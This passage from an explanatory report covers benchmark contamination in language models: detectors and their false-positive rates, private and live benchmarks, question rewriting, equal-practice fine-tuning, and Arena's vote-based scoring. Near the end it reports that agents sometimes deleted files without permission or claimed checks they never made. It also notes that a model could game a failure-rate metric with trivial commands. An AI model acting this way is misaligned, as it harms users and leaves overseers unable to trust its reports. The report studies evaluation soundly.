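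Fine-tuning the four reasoning models on the benchmarks raised their average scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points. It also raised their confidence about as much on the unseen halves of the benchmarks as on the seen halves. The models had apparently learned how to approach this kind of question, so there was little difference for the detectors to measure. Part of the gain may therefore be real improvement on similar questions, but the score would still mislead anyone who assumed the model had not seen the test.

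These results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and some of the benchmarks are small. Each year's AIME maths competition has only 30 questions, so its AUC is calculated from 15 seen and 15 unseen questions. The averages across benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the result for any one benchmark.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

Combining weak evidence from many questions should work better than judging each question alone. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that combine evidence this way. The tests covered 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, 21 of them trained to follow instructions.

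LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with a reference set that the model hasn't seen. It calculates perplexity and similar measures for both sets, trains a simple classifier to combine these measures, and runs a t-test on held-out questions. A p-value below 0.1 counts as detection. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a language model to write the reference set. CoDeC, like the method in *Uncovering the Tells*, tests whether other examples from the dataset help the model. It reports contamination if an example lowers the model's confidence on more than 80% of the texts.

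Across 335 checks on models with known training data, the methods were right 201 times, or 60%. That figure overstates how well they detect contamination, because a method can often be right by always giving the same answer. On four parts of Pythia's training collection, CoDeC reported contamination for every training set and every test set, so it was right in half of the 32 cases. Dataset Inference was right in 28, because the training and test sets were random samples from the same sources.

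The researchers then tried a more realistic case with three sizes of OLMo 2. The models had trained on the official training questions of GSM-8K, but not on its test questions or any part of MMLU or DROP. For all three sizes, Dataset Inference correctly flagged the GSM-8K training questions but also wrongly flagged those of MMLU and DROP, giving six false positives in 18 checks.

This is probably the date-and-style problem again. Each benchmark's test questions served as the unseen reference set, but the two parts of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or construction, and the method may have detected that difference.

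Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of the 15 OLMo 2 checks it could run, but a method that never reported contamination would have been right in 12. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference also needs far more text than a benchmark contains. With only 2,000 texts per set, its artificial reference texts were easy to distinguish from real ones, and it was right in 12 of 32 Pythia checks. With reference sets generated from nearly all the available text, it was right in 23.

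CoDeC was right in 9 of the 18 OLMo 2 checks and rated GSM-8K's test questions at least as suspicious as its training questions. None of the three methods could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. This is a serious limitation because developers may legitimately train on the official training questions.

Results were also poor for specialised models. Dataset Inference missed the training questions of the medical benchmark MedQA in all seven medical models. The researchers then applied it to companies' models whose training data is unknown. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family it didn't flag for GSM-8K's training questions, and Gemma 3's CoDeC scores were also lower, so the researchers inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on those questions. This is only weak evidence, given how often Dataset Inference missed known training data.

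### Why a positive result can mislead

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false positives if few of the models it checks are contaminated. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 model-benchmark pairs, and in 100 of them the model has trained on the benchmark. The detector catches 90% of the contaminated pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, roughly the rates for Lau and colleagues' method on open models. It would then flag 90 contaminated pairs and 45 clean ones, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

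The detector flags 90 contaminated cases and 45 clean ones (5% of 900). Only 90 of its 135 accusations are correct, or 67%. In general, if π is the share of cases that are contaminated, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate, then

P(contaminated | flagged) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The table shows the result for a detector that catches 90% of contaminated cases.

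| Share of cases contaminated | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 49% | 32% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Dataset Inference uses a threshold of p < 0.1, which allows a 10% false-positive rate even when the test's assumptions hold. If a tenth of the cases tested are contaminated, about half of the positive results will be wrong. When the assumptions fail, as they apparently did for MMLU and DROP, the false-positive rate can be far higher.

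Checking many benchmarks also raises the chance of a false positive. With a 10% false-positive rate and ten independent checks, an uncontaminated model has a 65% chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Reporting only that result would make the evidence of contamination look much stronger than it is.

How likely a positive result is to be correct also depends on what share of models trained on the benchmark, which nobody knows for leading models. If most of them did train on a popular old benchmark, a positive result is probably correct, but the investigator had good reason to suspect contamination before running the test.

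### What an outside audit can support

A positive result is most convincing when an uncontaminated model would be very unlikely to produce it. Examples are a tiny p-value from the ordering test on a properly shuffled benchmark, and a model reciting arbitrary details, as with the SWE-bench fixes.

Weaker methods can still help investigators decide where to look. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and find the outliers. They advise against Dataset Inference unless the investigator has unseen questions that closely match the suspect ones. A negative result from any of these methods is poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated, particularly after reinforcement learning.

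Ravaut and colleagues cite a review of 225 papers by Simone Balloccu and others, which found that about 42% had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Together, these papers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks. This shows that OpenAI received the data, but not that it trained models on it.

Disclosed training data is stronger evidence because an investigator can find the question itself, check whether the answer is next to it, and count the copies. The investigator can also see whether the question came from the training or test part of the benchmark, and at what stage the model trained on it. Other people can repeat the search. Outsiders found GPQA's test questions this way in Soofi S's published data.

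Contamination is hard to find even with access to the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models from scratch and found that the n-gram definitions in developers' reports were inadequate for identifying contamination. A search also has to look for reworded and translated questions. It can cover only the data that the developer has published, and when Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024, none of the developers had disclosed their training data.

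*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* proposes that developers also release versions of a model saved during training. Investigators could then test a version from before reinforcement learning, when contaminated fine-tuning is easier to detect. This would help less if the contamination happened in the last stage of training and included written-out reasoning, since the detectors found little evidence of such contamination even immediately afterwards.

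## Can fixed tests be protected or replaced with fresh ones?

Evaluators can try to keep a test out of training data, rewrite it after it leaks, or regularly replace its questions. All three still score answers with an answer key or automatic test, so they need no human voters. New questions are the most dependable protection against memorised answers, but developers can still train models on similar ones. Some researchers therefore propose giving every model the same practice before the test.

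### Keeping a test out of training data

The simplest protection is a canary string, the marker mentioned earlier that lets developers find and delete benchmark files. Investigators can also use it, because a model that reproduces the marker has almost certainly trained on one of those files.

This works only if developers know about the marker and act on it, as Chen and colleagues point out. BIG-bench has a canary string, but parts of the benchmark still ended up in GPT-4's training data. A developer who wants a higher score can delete the marker and keep the questions. Outsiders usually can't check. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with tests.

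Encryption protects a test even when developers never look for markers. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Alon Jacovi and others to publish test data only in encrypted form, under a licence that forbids derivative versions. A web crawler then collects scrambled text, but a researcher with the key can still run the test. The protection fails once someone posts a decrypted copy.

Encrypting the file doesn't protect the questions during the test, because the model needs them in readable form. To test a company's model, an evaluator normally has to send the decrypted questions to the company's servers. A system called TRUCE uses secure computing methods to keep both the questions and the model's parameters confidential, but this takes extra computing power.

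Some benchmarks have public questions and hidden answers. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tasks, only an authorised evaluator has the test answers. This keeps the official answers off the web, but anyone can solve the questions and post their own solutions. Hiding the answers also makes it harder for other researchers to check the marking or study a model's mistakes.

In a fully private test, the questions are secret too, so outsiders have to trust whoever runs it to prevent leaks, give no developer early access, and use sound questions. OpenAI found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading their descriptions and tests, which outsiders can't do with a private benchmark. Secrecy also doesn't help if the answers are in public documents, as with the private genomics test described earlier.

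### Whether private tests last longer

If leaks were the main reason benchmarks become saturated, private ones should stay useful longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign of this, although only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They also fitted a statistical model that accounted for age, size, format and other properties. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, but being private was not reliably associated with saturation.

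With only four private benchmarks, even a large difference could be due to chance. Of all 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) were highly saturated. If private and public benchmarks became highly saturated equally often, there would still be about a 7% chance (0.52⁴) that none of the four private ones was, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A simple count of saturated benchmarks therefore couldn't have shown that secrecy helps, even if it does.

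The result is also weak evidence about contamination, because models can saturate a private test by learning the task. Secrecy can therefore prevent contamination without keeping a test useful for longer.

Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems than among the other 20. But they counted contamination together with wrong answers, ambiguous questions and other faults, and the benchmarks with problems were on average about 20 months older. They recommend that designers refresh questions regularly instead of relying on secrecy alone.

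### Rewriting old questions

Writing good new questions is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's 448 questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each, and that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam set aside $500,000 for theirs. Rewriting an existing benchmark with software is much cheaper, so Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing it.

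They looked for two properties. A rewritten benchmark has high fidelity if an uncontaminated model gets the same questions right and wrong as it did on the original. It has high resistance if training on the original doesn't change which of the rewritten questions a model gets right. If H is the share of questions on which two sets of results differ, then

Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original, clean model on rewritten)

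Resistance = 1 − H(clean model on rewritten, contaminated model on rewritten)

The table shows an invented example with five questions.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clean model, rewritten questions | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Contaminated model, rewritten questions | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

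The clean model scores 40% on both versions, but its results differ on two questions, so fidelity is only 0.6. Comparing total scores would not have shown these differences. The contaminated model's result differs from the clean model's on Q2, so resistance is 0.8.

For the real experiment, Sun and colleagues chose ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Three detectors (Min-K% Prob, the ordering test and TS-Guessing) had found no contamination in any of them on five benchmarks. These detectors often miss contamination, so some of the models may still have been contaminated. None of them could have trained on RepliQA, though, because this set of questions about fictional people and places came out too late.

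The researchers then contaminated the models in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned each model once on the mixture. For intensive contamination, they fine-tuned each model three times on only the benchmark.

Sixteen of the rewriting strategies are meant to preserve a question's meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating the text or shuffling the options. In the other four, a language model writes a new question based on the old one. The table shows average results on MMLU.

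| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Without rewriting, mild contamination changed the models' results on 11.8% of the questions. Replacing words with synonyms reduced this only to 11.2%, and MPA, which rewords the question and changes the options, reduced it to 9.9%. New questions reduced it to 3%. No meaning-preserving strategy was significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged on all five benchmarks, and the strategies that changed the meaning had low fidelity.

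The results also varied between benchmarks, so a strategy that works on one may fail on another. Translation into Chinese did not help on MMLU, but on RepliQA it raised resistance to mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962.

Some of the rewritten questions were faulty. One original question was "At what age can you vote?" MPA added a background passage that limited the question to the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The new version asked how this reaction compares with other acid–base reactions, which is much harder. A language model that writes a new question also has to supply the answer, which may be wrong. People would have to check the results, so automation would save much less work.

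Fidelity is a strict standard, though. If a clean model gets 60% right on two unrelated but equally hard sets of questions, its results will match on only about 52% of randomly matched pairs (0.6² + 0.4²). New questions can therefore have low fidelity even if they measure the same skill equally well. GSM1k was a useful replacement for GSM-8K even though their problems don't match one-to-one. The study is good evidence against simple rewording, but not against writing a new test of similar difficulty.

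### Tests with dated questions

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both introduced in 2024, use recent questions to avoid overlap with models' training data. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 questions on maths, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many use recent material, such as news articles, film synopses and maths competitions.

In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to the abstract of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key, so the developers can produce and mark new questions quickly.

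White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test would change roughly every six months. They also withhold each new batch for a month, which keeps about a sixth of the test private. If they always replaced the oldest questions first, training data that ended three months before a model was tested could contain at most half of the questions, and data that ended six months before could contain none.

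This assumes that new questions use new material, but some don't. Some of LiveBench's maths questions are modified versions of competition problems up to 11 months old. One coding task asks the model to finish a partial solution from a public GitHub repository that already contained the complete solution. White and colleagues call LiveBench "contamination-limited" rather than contamination-free.

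*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies the same idea to programming, using problems from sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder. Because each problem has a publication date, evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. White and colleagues cite two studies, including *LiveCodeBench*, in which scores fell sharply on Codeforces problems published after the cutoff.

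An older model can help check whether the later problems are simply harder. Suppose a model scores 60% on problems published before its training cutoff and 40% on later ones. An older model, whose training data ended before either group was published, scores 45% and 43%. The later problems are then probably only a little harder, and most of the first model's drop needs another explanation, such as memorised solutions.

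One of the studies also found that, among problems from before the cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Memorisation would produce this pattern, although people may also post easy problems more often.

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) treats a changing judge, such as the language model that grades answers to MT-Bench, as another protection against contamination. But a developer can still train a model on good answers to MT-Bench's fixed questions.

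### The cost of staying fresh

In their survey *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (EMNLP 2025), Chen and colleagues propose criteria for judging dynamic benchmarks, which are benchmarks whose questions change. The answers should be correct, and developers should be able to produce many questions cheaply. Different versions should share few questions but be about equally hard. The questions should also be varied, and people should be able to understand how the developers produced them. Chen and colleagues found that existing dynamic benchmarks don't fully meet these criteria.

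LiveBench measures correctness well because every question has a definite answer, but keeping its questions fresh takes continual work. To limit the cost of testing, White and colleagues keep only 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard. Testing 50 models on 200 questions a month means collecting 10,000 answers.

LiveBench's difficulty also changes, partly on purpose. White and colleagues choose which tasks to update mainly by their age and how easy they are for current models, so that the test keeps challenging the best models. A score of 60 in one month may therefore not be comparable to a score of 60 six months later, unless the developers retest the earlier model. After the first two updates, the average score of models tested on every version was about 1.2% lower.

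The rankings hardly changed between successive versions, with correlations above 0.997, but most of the questions hadn't changed either. The first update added 90 questions to bring the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132. These updates are therefore weak evidence that the rankings would hold if every question were replaced.

Both projects' developers promised regular updates, without which a live test becomes static. LiveBench had 18 tasks in six categories in 2024. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) collected LiveBench leaderboard results for 58 models on 21 tasks in seven categories, and still describes the updates as monthly.

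The types of question change more slowly than the questions. LiveBench includes zebra puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out, for example, which person in a line has which hobby. A program generates these puzzles, so model developers can generate as many practice puzzles as they like. Training on them would probably raise a model's score even if every puzzle in the test were new.

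LiveBench also leaves out tasks without a definite answer, such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena's. Testing models on fresh questions with an answer key therefore gave broadly similar results to having people vote.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practising for a benchmark to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics, which took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

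Moritz Hardt, one of these researchers, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He and his colleagues argue that developers under competitive pressure will inevitably prepare for known tests, and that nobody can reliably detect or prevent this. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before comparing them.

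This removed newer models' lead over older ones on MMLU and GSM-8K. To check the method, the researchers created a similar lead by fine-tuning copies of models from before November 2023 on the practice data. The copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM-8K. After the researchers fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further on the same data, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

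The method can change which models look best. Qwen 1.5 initially appeared better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computing power used in training, but after all three families had equal practice, none was clearly ahead.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining much knowledge. In the usual version of MMLU, a model sees four options and picks a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1.

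In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With fine-tuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

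Ranking models after equal practice measures their potential rather than their current performance. This is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to a particular job, but less useful to someone who wants to use it as it is. The method also takes more resources than ordinary testing and needs suitable practice questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. Some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, so outsiders often can't apply the method to them.

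The choice of practice data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

They propose a method that needs no separate practice set:

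1. Choose one question from the benchmark and use reinforcement learning to train the model on it, with the correct answer as the guide.
2. Have the model answer each of the other questions several times.
3. Treat its most common answer to each question as correct, and reward it for giving that answer.

With this method, the choice of the first question changed the MATH500 result by less than 1%. The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost vanished after every model had the same preparation. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had learned from a stronger model and stayed ahead.

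This method trains models on the test's own questions, but gives them the answer to only one. To check whether the models were only adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the gains carried over to similar questions.

A model that has memorised test answers may keep its advantage even when all models get equal practice. Practice can even restore an advantage that had faded, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. A fair comparison therefore requires new test questions as well as equal practice.

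## How does an arena rank models, and why should it resist contamination?

On an arena, users ask the questions and judge the answers, and a statistical model turns their votes into a score for each language model. The argument that this design protects against contamination rests on three premises, each of which, if true, would prevent a different problem.

### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A user types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. Users who can't decide yet can continue the conversation with both models before voting. The site supplies no prompts, so a battle could start with a request for a wedding speech or a page of broken code. After each vote, the site picks two models for the next battle.

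Chiang and colleagues asked users to choose between answers rather than score them because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme. In the 243,329 conversations they had collected by January 2024, the average prompt was 95 tokens long and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most users voted after a single exchange.

The votes are only useful if users don't know which model wrote which answer. A user could ask the models who made them, so Chiang and colleagues discarded conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its developer. The site also lets people choose which two models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count towards the rankings.

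Chiang and colleagues showed evenly matched pairs of models more often than uniform random pairing would, because it takes more votes to tell which of the two is better. In a simulation, their method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. Arena's policy requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, but the other may be an unreleased version under a codename.

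According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through since March 2026, and has counted the votes from them since May. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder than usual, and more of them involve code.

### From votes to scores

A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a strength, ξ, and assuming that the difference between two strengths determines how often one model beats the other:

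P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing.

To make the numbers look like chess ratings, Arena says it multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. (For strengths defined with e, as above, the multiplier that gives those odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174.) With R for a model's arena score, the formula becomes

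P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the exponent is −0.25 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. A should therefore win about 64 of every 100 decisive votes between them. Smaller leads are close to a coin toss:

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

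The basic formula doesn't account for ties. One way to include them is to count each tie as half a win for each model, and the table then gives a model's wins plus half its ties. If a fifth of the votes were ties, a model with a 100-point lead would win 67.5% of the remaining votes.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. Each vote adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the formula's probability for the result. If A has a 64% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.45 when A wins and 1.02 when B wins. A computer adjusts all the strengths together to minimize the total penalty.

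Suppose three models, A, B and C, fight 100 battles per pair. A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 70 times. The first two results suggest gaps of 100 points each, which would put A 200 points above C and predict 76 wins rather than 70. No set of scores fits all three results exactly. The best fit is 1,083 for A, 1,000 for B and 917 for C, which predicts about 62 wins for A over B and 72 for A over C. A's predicted total is therefore 134 wins, the same as its actual total.

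The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair. Without the weights, the fit would mostly reflect the pairs shown more often.

The fit can also correct for known distortions. In the battles that start mid-conversation, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own developer's model had written the earlier replies. It added a term to the formula for each effect. If b is the advantage of being on the left, the probability that the left-hand model wins is

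P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_right − ξ_left − b))

If the position term b were 0.1, the model shown on the left would win 52.5% of decisive votes against an equally good model, and the fit would attribute the extra 2.5 percentage points to position rather than quality.

Giving each model a single strength is a simplification, because a model may be much better at some tasks than at others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points on the arena scale. The samples are small, but an overall score depends on what users ask.

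### What a confidence interval means for rank

Two equally good models will rarely get the same score, since each vote is partly a matter of chance. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If it repeated the process many times with new votes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give.

If model A wins 520 of 1,000 decisive battles against model B, it leads by about 14 rating points. The 95% interval for that lead is about 14 ± 22, so B could easily be the better model. With 5,200 wins in 10,000 battles, the interval shrinks to 14 ± 7, and A is very probably ahead. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many votes.

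In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues gave a model a rank of 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. In November 2025, Arena replaced this with two figures. The raw rank is the model's place in order of score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

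Best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

An invented leaderboard shows the difference:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank under the 2024 rule | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,492 | 1,487–1,497 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
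| C | 1,487 | 1,482–1,492 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| D | 1,470 | 1,464–1,476 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A is first by raw rank, but B could be better, since their intervals overlap. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, A and C also count as tied because both could be second, even though A's whole interval is above C's. The intervals are therefore a better guide to whether two models differ.

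These intervals account only for random variation in the sample of votes. If voters share a bias, or the prompts are unrepresentative, collecting more votes narrows the interval around an incorrect value.

### Three premises

Chiang and colleagues listed contamination, saturation, overfitting and a poor match with human preferences among the risks of static tests. They followed DynaBench, an earlier project that recommended live tests with people involved. The case that Arena resists contamination combines three claims, one each about prompts, answers and judges.

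The claim about prompts is that users write them after the models were trained. This is always true in one sense, because users can only type a prompt to a model and vote on its answer once it has been trained.

If a prompt is also new in substance, the training data cannot contain the question or its answer in any wording or language. That rules out direct contamination, and also temporal contamination, because training ended before anyone wrote the question. But a user can type an old riddle or paste in a homework problem that may already be in the training data. An arena's resistance to contamination therefore depends heavily on how often users repeat old prompts.

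Chiang and colleagues used software to group the prompts by topic and found 600 groups, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts. This variety makes it hard to prepare for an arena by studying a few subjects. But it is weak evidence that the prompts are new, since a thousand copies of one riddle would all fall into the same small group.

A completely new prompt can still be affected by derivative contamination, if the model was trained on the document behind the question, and by distributional contamination, if it was trained on many similar problems. Neither is necessarily a drawback for someone choosing a model, because the same training will also help with real requests.

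The claim that an arena can't suffer from leaked labels (expected answers), because it has no answer key to memorise, holds for prompts like the wedding speech, which has no single right answer. The ferry question does have one, 108. Arena doesn't store it, but a model that had memorised it would probably win the vote.

One argument for arenas is that nobody knows in advance who will vote. This makes it harder to tune a model to please a known grader, but has little to do with training data. Such tuning is possible with MT-Bench because a developer can have GPT-4 grade as many practice answers as they like. A developer can't tailor an answer to an individual arena voter, but the score averages over thousands of voters, so the developer only needs to know what most of them like.

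| Premise | What it blocks if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users write new prompts after training | Direct contamination, including reworded and translated copies; temporal contamination | Derivative and distributional contamination |
| No answer key exists | Leaked labels | Memorised answers to questions that have a right answer |
| Nobody knows who will judge | Tuning to one known grader | Tuning to the average voter |

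Only the first premise, that users write new prompts, prevents a model from having seen the question. If users typed only old prompts, a model trained on good answers to them would win votes even without an answer key, no matter who voted. A model with web access could also look up an old question during the battle.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective that ran it, moved it to its own website, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in 2025 and changed its name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026, saying it had "outgrown the 'LM'" (language model). By then it also ranked models that make images and video.

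The platform has grown since the 2024 paper, which reported 240,000 votes. In June 2026, in *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors and totals of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or roughly one vote for every nine conversations. The $100M is annualised revenue from selling evaluations, and Arena's customers include the labs whose models it ranks. In October, Arena announced a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

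Arena no longer rates models only by votes. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional rating while human votes accumulate. Agent Arena, introduced on 4 June, was a larger change. It ranks models on longer jobs, such as building a website or debugging a program. The user works with one unnamed model, which can search the web, write files and run commands. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved research.

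There is no second answer to compare, so Agent Arena doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each session to a model at random and measures what happens:

Effect of model m = average result in sessions assigned to m − average result across all models, with each model counted equally

If users confirm success on 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 62%, that model's effect is +8 points. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because each model should get a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. However, the system may switch models partway through if a response is likely to fail, which could make the comparison less clear if it happens often.

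As of November 2026, Arena averages four such measures:

- **Task completion:** how often users confirm that the job is done.
- **Praise vs complaint:** whether users' messages contain more praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** how well the model responds to corrections. Since September, the measure also rewards models that need fewer of them.
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely the model makes mistakes when running commands.

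*Coding Index*, a leaderboard that Arena published on 22 November 2026, covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points, 107 more than the next model. These scores don't come from head-to-head votes, so the 107-point lead doesn't imply a 65% win rate, as the same lead in arena scores would.

Agent sessions may satisfy the first premise better than chat does. A user's unfinished project, unlike a SWE-bench task, usually has no published fix that the model could have memorized in training.

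The third premise is weaker, though, because part of the scoring now follows published rules. Since October, a language model has labeled which failed commands were the agent's fault, and the score depends on failures per command. In principle, a developer could improve the score by training a model to run many trivial commands that never fail.

On 8 October 2026, Arena added the Alignment Index, which measures how well agents act as people intend. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, based on three kinds of failure: exceeding the user's request or permissions, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that an unfinished task is complete. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

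A vote could easily miss such failures, since a user who believes a false claim of success may well approve the result. The index needs many sessions to measure rare failures precisely. If the sessions were split equally among the models, each model would have about 3,300, and a failure rate of 1% would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

### Arenas for particular jobs

Other arenas apply the same design to narrower tasks. Arena's own Search Arena compares models that search the web. Copilot Arena shows programmers two code completions as they work, and SciArena collects votes on answers to scientific questions that draw on the research literature.

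*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for data analysis. Users upload a dataset and a question, and two models each produce a full report. The user picks one model and the site picks the other, but the site hides which model wrote which report until the user has voted. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, and Claude Opus 5 came first.

Each model took part in an average of 340 comparisons. Against an evenly matched opponent, that many votes would give a 95% interval of about ±37 points, so a small arena can separate strong models from weak ones but not rank models of similar strength. Contamination is also still possible, because the tasks depend on the data people upload. A user's own sales records are probably new to every model, but the models may have been trained on years of published analyses of a famous practice dataset.

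## Do arena prompts stay unseen, and can developers train for the arena?

Most prompts on Arena are new to the site, but between a fifth and a quarter resemble earlier ones. Developers can also raise a model's score without knowing the exact prompts, by training it on the kinds of prompt that Arena users write or by testing many versions and publishing the one that voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated these practices in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers.

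Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere's models compete on the arena, so the company had an interest in the findings, which the paper acknowledges. The study began after Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. When the researchers asked the organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once.

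LMArena, as Arena was then called, answered the paper's claims one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It too had an interest in the dispute, since its ranking is only useful if people trust it.

### How often users repeat prompts

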